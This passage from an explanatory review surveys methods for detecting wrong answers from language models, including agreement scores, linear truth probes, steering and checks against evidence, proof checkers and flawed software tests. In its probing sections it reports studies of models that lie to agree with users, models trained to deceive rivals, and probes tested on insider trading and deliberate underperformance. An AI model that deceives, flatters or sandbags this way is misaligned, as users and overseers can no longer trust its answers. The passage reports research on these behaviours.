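Reversing a score is a form of refitting, so it requires labelled answers. A reversal that works in one domain may also fail in another. Reversed semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.70 on the commonsense questions but 0.45 on TruthfulQA, where the original direction would have given 0.55. If these figures are right, neither "more variation means more risk" nor the opposite rule would have worked in both domains. But the evidence is thin, because the commonsense set had only 5 wrong answers and the TruthfulQA set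 had only about 14 right ones.

Asking the model to rate each claim in its own answer from 1 to 10 worked best overall. The AUROC was 0.72 on commonsense questions, 0.71 on TruthfulQA and 0.56 on the Google searches. The link between ratings and correctness had the same direction in all three, which counts in favour of the fixed-indicator claim, but 0.56 is too close to chance to be of much use.

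*When the Wrong Key Wins*, from September 2026, used a somewhat larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and more answers. It compared older methods with its own perturbation method, which removes the keyword that most affects the model's choice between two candidate answers and measures how the choice changes. The table gives AUROC values on questions about scientists (ScientistQA), trivia (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and reading passages (DROP).

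| Method | ScientistQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword perturbation | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.919 |
| Best probe of internal states | 0.657 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.869 |
| SelfCheckGPT (agreement) | 0.580 | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.765 |
| Semantic entropy (agreement) | 0.528 | 0.708 | 0.503 | 0.752 |

No family of methods was best on every benchmark. Perturbation did best on trivia and reading, a probe did best on mathematics, and on ScientistQA a method that could read the scientists' full profiles beat all of these methods. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the perturbation method and the probes were trained on labelled answers, unlike the two agreement methods.

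*When the Wrong Key Wins* explains the pattern by dividing errors into four kinds. A model may never have learned the fact, may have learned something false, may have learned the fact but be distracted by something in the question, or may reason differently on each attempt. In the paper's example of distraction, a question describes a musician who was on the Warner Bros. label but not associated with the All-Stars. The model chose Eric Clapton over Rod Stewart, although Clapton was associated with the All-Stars. Removing the mention of Warner Bros. may correct the answer, whereas asking again may well produce Clapton again.

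This explanation is plausible but incomplete. It implies that agreement should work fairly well on GSM8K, where 20% of the errors came from unstable reasoning, compared with 2% on TriviaQA. SelfCheckGPT did do well on GSM8K, scoring 0.790, but semantic entropy, which also relies on agreement, scored 0.503, no better than chance. How a method compares answers evidently matters as well as the kind of error. Users also can't easily apply the classification to choose a detector for a new answer, because sorting the errors required separate tests with known answers.

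### Combining indicators

If every indicator misses some errors, how much it helps to combine several depends on whether they miss the same ones. Suppose a flag from either of two detectors multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by four. Flags from both multiply the odds by 16 if the flags are independent among right answers and among wrong ones, but by only four if the second detector always gives the same result as the first.

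Combining signals improved detection in some tests but not in others. *When the Wrong Key Wins* combined keyword perturbation with SelfCheckGPT. On GSM8K, perturbation alone scored between 0.73 and 0.76, SelfCheckGPT alone scored 0.783, and the two together scored 0.821. The combination did not help on ScientistQA. On trivia questions, combining perturbation with a probe lowered one model's score from 0.902 to 0.866. For chest X-rays, *HalluCXR* added confidence, question type and another feature to a detector that used only length, which raised the AUROC from 0.843 to 0.858.

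Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, combined four scores that all compare 20 answers to the same question. Their method works like this:

1. Collect about 1,000 questions that the model reliably gets right.
2. For each score, find what share of those questions look at least as suspicious as the new one.
3. Flag the new question if one of these shares is extremely small, or if several are fairly small.

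For a false-alarm rate of 10%, the theorem gives thresholds of roughly 1.2% if only one score is unusual and 4.8% if all four are. The experiments used thresholds tuned to the data.

The main advantage of combining the scores was protection against choosing the wrong one when the type of question isn't known in advance. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a simple count of overlapping wording was the best single score on CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, where it caught 73% of the error-prone questions at a false-alarm rate of 10%. On trivia questions it was the worst and caught 45%. The combination caught 68% on CoQA and 91% on trivia.

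The AUROC of the combination was above 0.8 for every model and above 0.9 for most, which looks much better than the results for agreement in other studies. But Li and colleagues counted a question as correct only if at least 18 of the 20 answers matched the reference, so a question that the model got right 17 times counted as an error. Because this definition of a correct answer requires agreement, it makes agreement look like a better indicator than it would be for single answers. The four components also share a weakness that combining them can't fix. If all 20 answers give G12D in the same words, all four scores will be reassuring.

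### Training a model to display an indicator

An indicator that works today may stop working if developers train models to display it. Suppose that 80% of a model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones give a specific reason. Seeing such a reason doubles the odds that an answer is right. If the developer then rewards the model for always giving a specific reason, nearly every answer will include one, and readers will no longer be able to use it to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The training might improve accuracy if looking for reasons helps the model to answer, but it might only make the answers look better.

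Wording is especially easy to change. In one of the physics questions used by Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-3.5 correctly said that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. It gave reasons for being sure when instructed to sound sure, and reasons for doubting the same answer when instructed to sound unsure. Participants responded to such wording whether or not it reflected the probability the model assigned to its answer. Prompts produced the wording in this study, but a developer could presumably produce the same effect more permanently by rewarding a confident tone during training.

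Training can also affect agreement. Kim and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues, who found that code written by language models varies less than the code they learned from, and that the effect is stronger after training on human feedback. If training narrows the range of answers without making them more accurate, the model will repeat some errors that used to vary. A developer who rewarded a model only for consistency would reward it equally for answering G12D ten times and for answering G12C ten times.

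Stated confidence is different because a developer can score it against whether the answer was right and reward the model accordingly. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. Under the Brier score, its expected penalty is 0.21 if it states 70% and 0.29 if it states 99%, so it does best by stating the true probability. The score also rewards giving higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones, so a model can't get the best score by stating its average accuracy every time. But a developer can calculate the penalty only for questions with known answers. A model could learn to state accurate probabilities for trivia and still be overconfident about drug interactions. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly calibrated on portraits but about 16 points too confident elsewhere.

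## Does a model carry one internal signal of truth across subjects?

If a model always gives KRAS G12D as sotorasib's target, nothing in its answers shows that it is wrong. But right and wrong answers might differ inside the model. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which anyone with the model's files can record. Researchers have looked for a pattern in these numbers that separates true statements from false ones. If one pattern worked for medicine, law and arithmetic, it would be the fixed indicator that wording, confidence and agreement have not provided.

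### How a linear probe works

The usual tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's activations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fit theirs like this:

1. Collect statements and label each one true or false. One of their sets has 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false.
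2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations for its last token at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, with 4,096 activations per token in each.
3. Subtract the average activations of the training statements, so that the values centre on zero.
4. Choose a weight for each activation so that true statements tend to get a positive weighted sum and false ones a negative sum.
5. Score a new statement with the same weights.

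With weights w and centred activations h, the score s and the estimated probability that the statement is true are:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + ... + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If there were only two activations, with weights 2 and −1, a statement with activations 0.8 and 0.4 would score 1.2, which gives a probability of 77%. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction. A simpler way to find one is to average the activations of the true statements and subtract the average for the false ones.

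*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a probe with 4,096 weights could find a truth direction even in a model that had learned nothing. When Llama-3.1-8B's learned parameters were replaced with random numbers, the AUROC of four kinds of probe fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. So the probes were detecting something the model had learned in training, although it may not be exactly truth. Bao and colleagues suspect it's an overlap between the facts and what people widely believe.

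A probe can also score well because the input's wording predicts the answer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing each probe with a classifier that uses only simple features of the input. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.80 and such a classifier has 0.75, the probe has made only a fifth of the possible improvement over the classifier, assuming the best achievable score is 1. Garg reanalysed four influential probing studies, one of them about truth, and found that the text alone largely explained some of their claims but not others.

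### Three things a probe might detect

Researchers have fitted probes to three different kinds of label, often under the same name, "truthfulness".

| Target | What the label records | Example of a case to flag |
|---|---|---|
| Input truth | Whether a statement the model reads is true | A user's text gives 1987 as the year the Bob Marley museum opened |
| Correctness | Whether the model's own answer is right | The model answers 1987 |
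| Lying | Whether the model asserts something it represents as false | The model represents 1986 as the right year but answers 1987 to agree with the user |

If a model has learned the wrong year and gives it, the answer is a sincere mistake. Even a perfect lie detector would miss the error, because the answer matches what the model learned. If the same model gives the correct year, 1986, only because a user insists on it, the model is lying even though its answer is correct.

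Someone who wants reliable answers needs to know whether they are correct. A lie detector can catch only errors that the model itself represents as false, and a probe for whether an input is true can help only where the model has learned the truth.

The labels don't always settle what a probe is tracking. In an experiment from *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a prompt gives a model a secret digit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true digit and a rival the other one. In conversations with allies, the true digit is always the answer the game calls for, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could be tracking either the truth or the answer the game calls for.

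Jayabahu fitted such a probe to a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to deceive rivals every time. In conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC for the true digit was 0.006, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true digit could still be recovered from them. However, the prompt states the digit, so this second probe may only have been detecting a stored copy of it.

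### Negated statements

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell showed that a classifier could tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, and Collin Burns and colleagues did the same without labels. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then reported that directions marking truth in the activations carried over to new topics and sentence structures. But Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements.

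Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes fitted on affirmative statements can fail badly on negated ones. They fitted probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were almost perfect on the first kind but had an AUROC near 0 on the second, which means they gave nearly every false negated statement a higher truth score than nearly every true one.

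One possible explanation is that the probe responds to whether the city and country belong together, which they do in both "Paris is in France", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is false. By the middle layers, probes fitted on ordinary statements also work on negated ones. Lennart Bürger and colleagues had earlier explained the failures by arguing that models use two directions, one whose meaning reverses in negated sentences and one whose meaning does not. Poulis and colleagues find both at layer 12, the layer Bürger's group studied. The direction that reverses dominates in earlier layers and fades in later ones, so they think the pair reflects a temporary stage in the model's processing.

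Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to weak models. They fitted probes on ordinary statements about one topic at a time and tested them on negated statements about the same topic. The probes transferred on none of the six topics for Llama-2-7B, four for each of Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for its instruction-tuned version. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, a lenient threshold, since 0.5 is chance. They also probed Llama-3.1-8B at layers 12 and 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong. A later layer might have given better results.

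Probes may still fail on negated statements in specialist subjects. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that on medical questions, probes failed on negated statements and on questions from a different collection, but usually still worked when the language was made more or less formal or technical.

### Training on many tasks

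A probe fitted on one collection of questions may learn peculiarities of that collection. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A probe fitted on part of TruthfulQA classified 82% of the rest correctly. On eight datasets from other tasks, it averaged 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

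They then assembled 49 datasets from 17 kinds of task. They fitted probes on 41 datasets from 14 of these kinds and tested them on the other three, which were short factual answers, summaries and sentence completions. On Llama-2-7B, the probes averaged about 70% accuracy, compared with 65% from asking the model whether each answer was correct. Ten examples from each training dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of the examples mattered more than their number.

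This experiment comes closer than most to testing the fixed-indicator claim, because it uses one direction and one cutoff on kinds of task the probe has never seen. The result supports a weak version of the claim, but the better of the two probes ranged in accuracy from 59% on one set of factual questions to 83% on another. Accuracy of 70% is also of limited practical use. If a detector caught 70% of errors and passed 70% of right answers in a domain where 5% of answers were wrong, only about 11% of the answers it flagged would be wrong.

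Liu and colleagues also raised the accuracy of one of their probes from 69% to 79% by adding training examples from the test datasets.

Most of these tests used answers that the model had not written. The false ones were often wrong options from multiple-choice questions, or plausible errors that Liu and colleagues generated with GPT models. The probes were therefore classifying text given to the model, which is closer to detecting whether an input is true than whether the model's own answers are correct.

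Bao and colleagues tested whether a probe fitted on simple statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements could also judge a model's own answers. They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. About 55% of the answers were right. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those it accepted were right. These figures imply that it accepted 93% of the right answers and about 65% of the wrong ones. So some of the probe's ability to judge statements carries over to judging answers, but a user who relied on it would still see most of the errors.

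### Three experiments from 2026

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer between five types of truth. They collected true and false statements of each type:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as inferences of the form "if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"
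- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, which used judgments about whether an action was wrong.

On Llama-3.3-70B, probes fitted on any one type worked well on the others. The AUROC was 0.99, for example, from definitional to empirical statements.

The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. The first was sycophantic lying, where a model changes its answer to agree with a user. Ying and colleagues asked the model a science question, then asked it again with an introduction from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie, but it may not be one. A person might sincerely reconsider on hearing that a physics professor disagrees, and the model switched more often when it was initially less confident. If the model had changed its assessment, a probe that detected no falsehood would be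 correct.

In the second kind, expectation-inverted lying, a prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues labelled the true statements as lies. Under this labelling, a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would have scored near 0, and one that tracked what the user expected would have scored near 1. The score of 0.55 is close to neither, which shows that the prompt disrupted the probes but doesn't directly measure how well they detect false answers.

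When Ying and colleagues fitted a single probe on all the domains together, including both kinds of lying, it performed well on every one. They conclude that some directions in a model work for many domains, some for a few and some for only one. To support this, they removed the shared directions from the activations and fitted new probes on one domain at a time. These probes still worked in their own domains but did little better than chance in most others.

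Poulis and colleagues varied the difficulty of the statements instead. Their easiest factual statements named one city and its country. Harder ones required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe fitted on the two-city version of this task had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city version, compared with 0.82 for a probe fitted on the five-city version itself. The two versions had the same subject and sentence pattern and differed only in the amount of counting. Performance dropped as soon as the list contained three cities. With two, the model can just check whether both are in the country.

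A truth direction depends on the prompt as well as on the model and the layer. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it rotated the truth direction for simple facts by almost 90 degrees. At some layers, a probe fitted without the question did much worse when the question was there.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* is the only one of the three that predicts errors in the model's own answers. It covers six domains and five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each domain, it measures how much each neuron, or individual unit, contributes to the model's output, then fits a classifier that selects a small set of neurons to predict errors. The average AUROC was 0.783 when the classifier was tested on the domain it was fitted on and 0.563 when it was tested on a different one. In the table, rows are the domains used for fitting, columns are the domains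 used for testing, and values are averages over the five models.

| Fitted on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
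| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

Refitting the detector worked in five of the six domains but hardly worked for code, where the task was to spot security flaws. So these results don't fully support even the claim that it works when refitted.

The classifier transferred better between law and science than between any other pair of subjects. The paper suggests this is because both involve structured reasoning. A more mundane explanation is that both datasets consist of multiple-choice questions, so the classifier may have learned how errors look in that format.

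Some classifiers transferred very poorly. For one model, the classifier fitted on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions, where chance is 0.5. The paper takes this to mean that the same neurons accompany errors in one domain and right answers in the other. The yes/no format could also explain this. If a model's mistakes about code are mostly a wrong "yes" and its mistakes about morality are mostly a wrong "no", a classifier that had only learned to recognise "yes" would do well on code and worse than chance on morality. Some of the test sets were also very small, and the smallest had 26 answers.

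### Do the results conflict?

Good transfer across five types of truth can be consistent with poor transfer across six domains, because the two experiments changed different things. Four of Ying and colleagues' five types consisted of short statements that followed the same request, "Please tell me a fact." The neuron experiment changed the subject, the format and the kind of mistake all at once. Its mistakes included answering a trivia question wrongly and misjudging whether a sentence of financial news is positive, which have little in common.

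Other results also suggest that a task's form can matter more than its subject. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect scores for a deception probe moved between geography, science and history, but the three datasets shared one template, and the paper leaves testing across formats to future work. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, a probe fitted on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simpler statements about cities, but a probe fitted on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums.

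The neuron classifiers may also have missed a general signal. Each had hundreds of thousands of measurements to choose from and 1,000 questions per domain. When the researchers refitted a classifier with a different random seed, on average less than half of all the neurons selected across the two fits were selected in both. With so many options, a classifier can easily select neurons that predict errors in only one domain, even if others would have worked in several. Ying and colleagues likewise point out that a probe's failure to transfer between domains does not show that no general truth direction exists.

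But the success of joint training doesn't show that the domains share anything either. Take a model with just three activations, and suppose that truth appears in a different one for each subject:

- In medicine, true statements have activations (1, 0, 0) and false ones (−1, 0, 0).
- In law, true statements have (0, 1, 0) and false ones (0, −1, 0).
- In arithmetic, true statements have (0, 0, 1) and false ones (0, 0, −1).

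A probe fitted on medicine and law together can combine two unrelated signals and look like a general detector of truth. With the weights (1, 1, 0), it scores every true statement in those subjects 1 and every false one −1, but it scores every arithmetic statement 0, so its AUROC there is 0.5. Real models have thousands of activations, which allows many such combinations, and Ying and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation of their general direction.

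Joint training therefore shows that one direction can work across a known set of domains. Showing that it works in a new domain requires leaving that whole domain out of the training data. The evidence from such tests is mixed. The probes fitted on the five types of truth were trained on neither kind of lying, and they failed on both. Liu and colleagues left out three whole kinds of task and got about 70%. Ying and colleagues' joint probe also did well on older tests involving insider trading, role-play and deliberate underperformance, which seem to have been outside its training data. If so, the probe transferred to new kinds of deception, but this doesn't show that it would transfer to sincere mistakes.

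It would help to know in advance whether a probe will transfer. Ying and colleagues report that a measure of similarity between two probes predicts transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit). If a and b are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test domain, the similarity is:

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The second probe was fitted on the test domain, where such probes had an AUROC above 0.95. Any probe whose scores closely track those of a nearly perfect probe will also do well, so the strong relationship isn't very surprising. Fitting the second probe also requires labels from the test domain, which would be enough to measure transfer directly. The formula helps explain why a probe transferred, but it doesn't remove the need for those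 labels.

### Labels and model size

A probe can detect whether a statement is true only if the model represents that information. If a model never learned the opening year of the Marley museum, its activations may be much the same for 1986 and 1987, even if the probe's training labels are accurate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets contain facts the models may not know. Difficult arithmetic raises the same problem. For three-step sums with the question "Is the following correct?", even a probe fitted on that task had an AUROC of only 0.59, possibly because the model had not worked out the sums. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's own answers, so their experiment can't show whether the model or the probe failed.

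The way researchers produce false examples can also make a probe look better than it is. If people wrote the true answers and GPT-4 wrote the false ones, a probe might learn to recognise GPT-4's style. *PARALLAX* (2026) criticises HaluEval, a popular benchmark, for putting the right and wrong answers in the same prompt, which lets a detector exploit differences in wording unrelated to the model's uncertainty. A probe that learned such a shortcut would appear to transfer to any other dataset made the same way.

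Most of these experiments used small models. Some limited evidence suggests that larger ones have a more general signal. Bao and colleagues found better transfer to negated statements in more capable models. Liu and colleagues' average on unseen tasks rose from 70% for Llama-2-7B to 74% for Llama-2-13B, but Mistral-7B reached 77%, so size can't be the whole explanation. In the neuron experiment, the gap between results within and across domains showed no trend with model size, though the range of sizes was narrow. The gap was largest for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and smallest for one with 8 billion.

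A probe fitted on a small model can't settle the question for a large one. *CHORD* (2026) tested three kinds of trained detector on three models of about 8 billion parameters, all with the same number of activations per token. Each detector worked well on the model it was fitted on but performed close to chance on the other two. A truth direction is specific to one model, and fitting one requires access to that model's activations, which companies don't usually give users of their commercial models.

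### Steering with a truth direction

If a truth direction were part of how a model chooses its answers, pushing the activations along it should make the answers more accurate. Ying and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how the push changed the ratio of the probabilities the model gave the two answers.

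Directions that worked for only one domain raised the ratio by about 5% on average, but the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The general direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so. Ying and colleagues think this is because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which is irrelevant to these questions. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the ratio even more. All the effects were small, and steering did not reliably change which answer the model made more likely.

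Two other experiments found no effect. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* reports that switching off the neurons that predicted errors changed the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) describes probes that could detect errors but not correct them.

A signal can be informative without being a cause, just as a fuel gauge can be accurate even though moving its needle doesn't add fuel. The steering results therefore don't count against using a general direction to detect errors, but they are a reason to worry about how long it will keep working. If the model doesn't use the direction to produce its answers, further training could change the answers without changing the direction to match.

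In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the later stages of training changed how truth directions relate to sycophancy. Probes fitted in the same way on four of the types of truth detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version and 0.62 in the chat version, which had gone through those stages.

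## Does checking against outside evidence work more generally?

Wording, confidence, agreement and activations all come from the model, so they reveal errors only if the model behaves differently when it is wrong. Outside evidence doesn't depend on the model. For example, a good drug database will list KRAS G12C as sotorasib's target no matter how often a model outputs KRAS G12D.

Evidence is also harder to fake through training, because a model can agree with an accurate database only by giving the right answer.

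What counts as evidence depends on the question.

| Evidence | Example | What a match establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Comparing a drug's target with a database entry | The document supports the answer |
| A calculation | Multiplying 89 by 97 to check the factors of 8,633 | The numbers satisfy the equation |
| A program's tests | Running new code on cases with known results | The code works on those cases |
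| A formal proof | Running a program that checks every step | The formal statement follows from the axioms |

In each row, a match may not show that the answer to the user's question is right. For example, the database may contain a mistake, or the tests may leave out the case that matters.

### A criterion or an instruction?

Comparing an answer with evidence is a test that applies to nearly every subject, but someone must first choose the evidence and decide what counts as a match. A pharmacist looks in a database, a lawyer reads a judgment and a programmer runs the code. Knowing how to do one of these checks is little help with the others.

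The step of comparing a claim with a document may be general. MiniCheck, a program from 2024, scores whether a document supports a claim, and it can run unchanged on drug labels and court judgments. If it worked equally well on both, it would be a fixed indicator of support, which Karpowicz distinguishes from truth. But someone still has to pick the right documents, which takes knowledge of the domain. A lawyer would know to check whether a later ruling had overturned an earlier one, but a program given only the earlier ruling will rate the obsolete rule as supported.

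"Compare it with evidence" is therefore better described as a general instruction that people have to apply differently in each domain. This is close to the claim that one method works everywhere if someone refits it locally, although refitting an evidence check can take less work than refitting a detector. The hospital's pharmacists had to label 500 of the chatbot's answers to fit a detector. A drug database already exists, and the hospital can use it to check future answers. The hospital would still need some labelled answers to find out how often the database check is right.

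For some questions, more evidence wouldn't help. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which would leave the car at home. The question already contains everything needed to answer it, so checking the answer means thinking the problem through again. On 500 everyday choices with similar traps, GPT-5.2 was wrong 8.8% of the time and DeepSeek's chat model 36.4%.

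### The Scientist QA experiment

Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment that compares evidence-based checks with several other detectors. They built its questions, called Scientist QA, like this:

1. They collected structured profiles of 9,090 scientists who have Wikipedia pages, and selected pairs with very similar profiles.
2. Google's Gemini wrote a description that roughly fitted both scientists in a pair, then added a fact that ruled one of them out.
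3. They used ChatGPT to remove faulty questions and proofread the rest, which left 2,925.

One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. The answer is Witten, because Einstein won the prize.

Models often got these questions wrong even when they had the facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low thinking setting, chose the wrong scientist 23.9% of the time. In 61% of those cases, it correctly answered separate questions about whether the decisive fact applied to each scientist. Stated confidence also sometimes failed to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. DeepSeek V3.2's chat model reported an average confidence of about 85% for both.

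To compare detectors, Hu and colleagues used answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The two profile checks both used MiniCheck.

| Method | Uses the scientists' profiles | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (disagreement in meaning among repeated answers) | No | 0.528 |
| Best probe of activations | No | 0.657 |
| One-sided profile check | Yes | 0.809 |
| Contrastive profile check | Yes | 0.987 |

Judging by their names, the one-sided check probably looks at one scientist's profile and the contrastive check compares both. Comparing them should help when the decisive fact is that something did not happen. Witten's profile lists no Nobel Prize in Physics, but it doesn't state that he never won one. Einstein's profile lists the prize, which rules him out.

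However, the profiles contain the facts that the questions are about, so anyone who read both profiles could answer without the model's help. When Hu and colleagues put the profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model configurations they tested made no mistakes, and the worst was wrong 3.4% of the time. The contrastive check therefore comes close to answering the question again with the profiles at hand. Hu and colleagues warn that this is not an even comparison with detectors that didn't have the profiles. The gap between 0.657 and 0.987 shows how valuable the right documents are, but it doesn't show that MiniCheck would beat a probe if both had the same information.

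The experiment also can't test whether the profiles are accurate. If a profile omitted a prize that a scientist had won, the answer key and the profile check could both be wrong in the same way, and the check's wrong verdict would be counted as correct. Outside the experiment, someone would also have to find the relevant documents, such as profiles of buildings for questions about buildings.

### A detector trained on mathematics

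A mathematical solution sets out its own steps, so a reader can find some errors without consulting anything else. A detector might learn to do the same, and perhaps then use the skill on other subjects. To test this, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained detectors that read only a question and its answer:

1. GPT-4o-mini answered a large set of mathematics problems.
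2. Four other models marked the passages they considered wrong.
3. Min and colleagues combined the marks, giving more weight to models that agreed better with a stronger model's labels on a small validation set.
4. They trained a small language model to give every token a score for how likely it was to be wrong.

The table shows how well the 8-billion-parameter detector located errors in flawed answers. The scores are token-level F1 values from 0 to 100, so they cannot be compared with the AUROC values for Scientist QA. The last column gives the scores of a detector also trained on mathematics answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash and on code from both models.

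| Test | Model that wrote the answers | Trained on GPT-4o-mini's mathematics | Trained on the wider mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 (mathematics) | GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Math-500 (mathematics) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.4 | 42.5 |
| CodeElo (code) | GPT-4o-mini | 49.4 | 73.6 |
| CodeElo (code) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.4 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench-Lite (code) | GPT-4o-mini | 41.3 | 70.2 |
| LiveCodeBench-Lite (code) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.6 | 56.8 |

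The original detector transferred only partly to code, and did worst when both the subject and the model were new. Adding code to the training data helped a lot, as expected under the refitted-method claim. But adding Gemini's mathematics answers hardly improved the score on Gemini's mathematics. That score may have stayed low simply because errors took up less of Gemini's answers, since F1 tends to be lower when fewer tokens are wrong. Min and colleagues report better transfer to mathematics answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Qwen model, and useful results on physics, graduate-level science and finance.

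The scores measure agreement with other AI models. GPT-5 and o3 supplied the labels for the mathematics test, and human raters rated a sample of them 4.63 out of 5. OpenAI, which makes both models, also made two of the four models that marked the training answers. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company tend to share mistakes, so the detector may have received some credit for reproducing those mistakes.

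With code, there is another option, because a programmer can run it and see what happens.

### What a proof checker certifies

A program can check a formal proof much more strictly than any detector can judge a written solution. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, accepts a proof only if every step follows. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes using Lean to test models on 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in the main test, and four other models solved none.

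Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement somebody typed in, but not that this statement means the same as the original problem. For example, if someone formalized the conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes but left out "greater than 2", an AI model could disprove the formal version by pointing out that 2 is not the sum of two primes. Lean would accept the proof, but the original conjecture would still be open.

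Fifty of the 68 problems already had formal statements from a Google project. An AI model wrote the statements for the other 18. Epoch AI, whose staff are not Lean experts, acknowledges that these may contain errors and is looking for more expert reviewers. It also says that Lean surely has bugs, but expects them to cause false positives only very rarely.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question, but this is a small task compared with checking the proof. After an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems with an 18-page proof, formalizing that proof took 1.2 million lines of code, largely because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. Nobody could check that much code by hand, but an expert only needs to compare the theorem's statement with Erdős's question.

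Passing a check is also much more informative than failing one. Every unsuccessful attempt in Epoch's main test ran out of time or money without a verified proof, so these failures don't show that the model's ideas were wrong.

### Errors in software tests

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and its answer counts as correct if the new code passes tests that the model can't see. Software engineers screened the problems in 2024, with three experts reviewing each of 1,699 candidates.

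OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a further audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team verified any flaw they reported. The audit found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.
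- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra features. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered two others as well.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones that a strong model often failed. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. A model that failed those 82 and solved the rest would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time, 80.9%.

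Passing tests can be misleading too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

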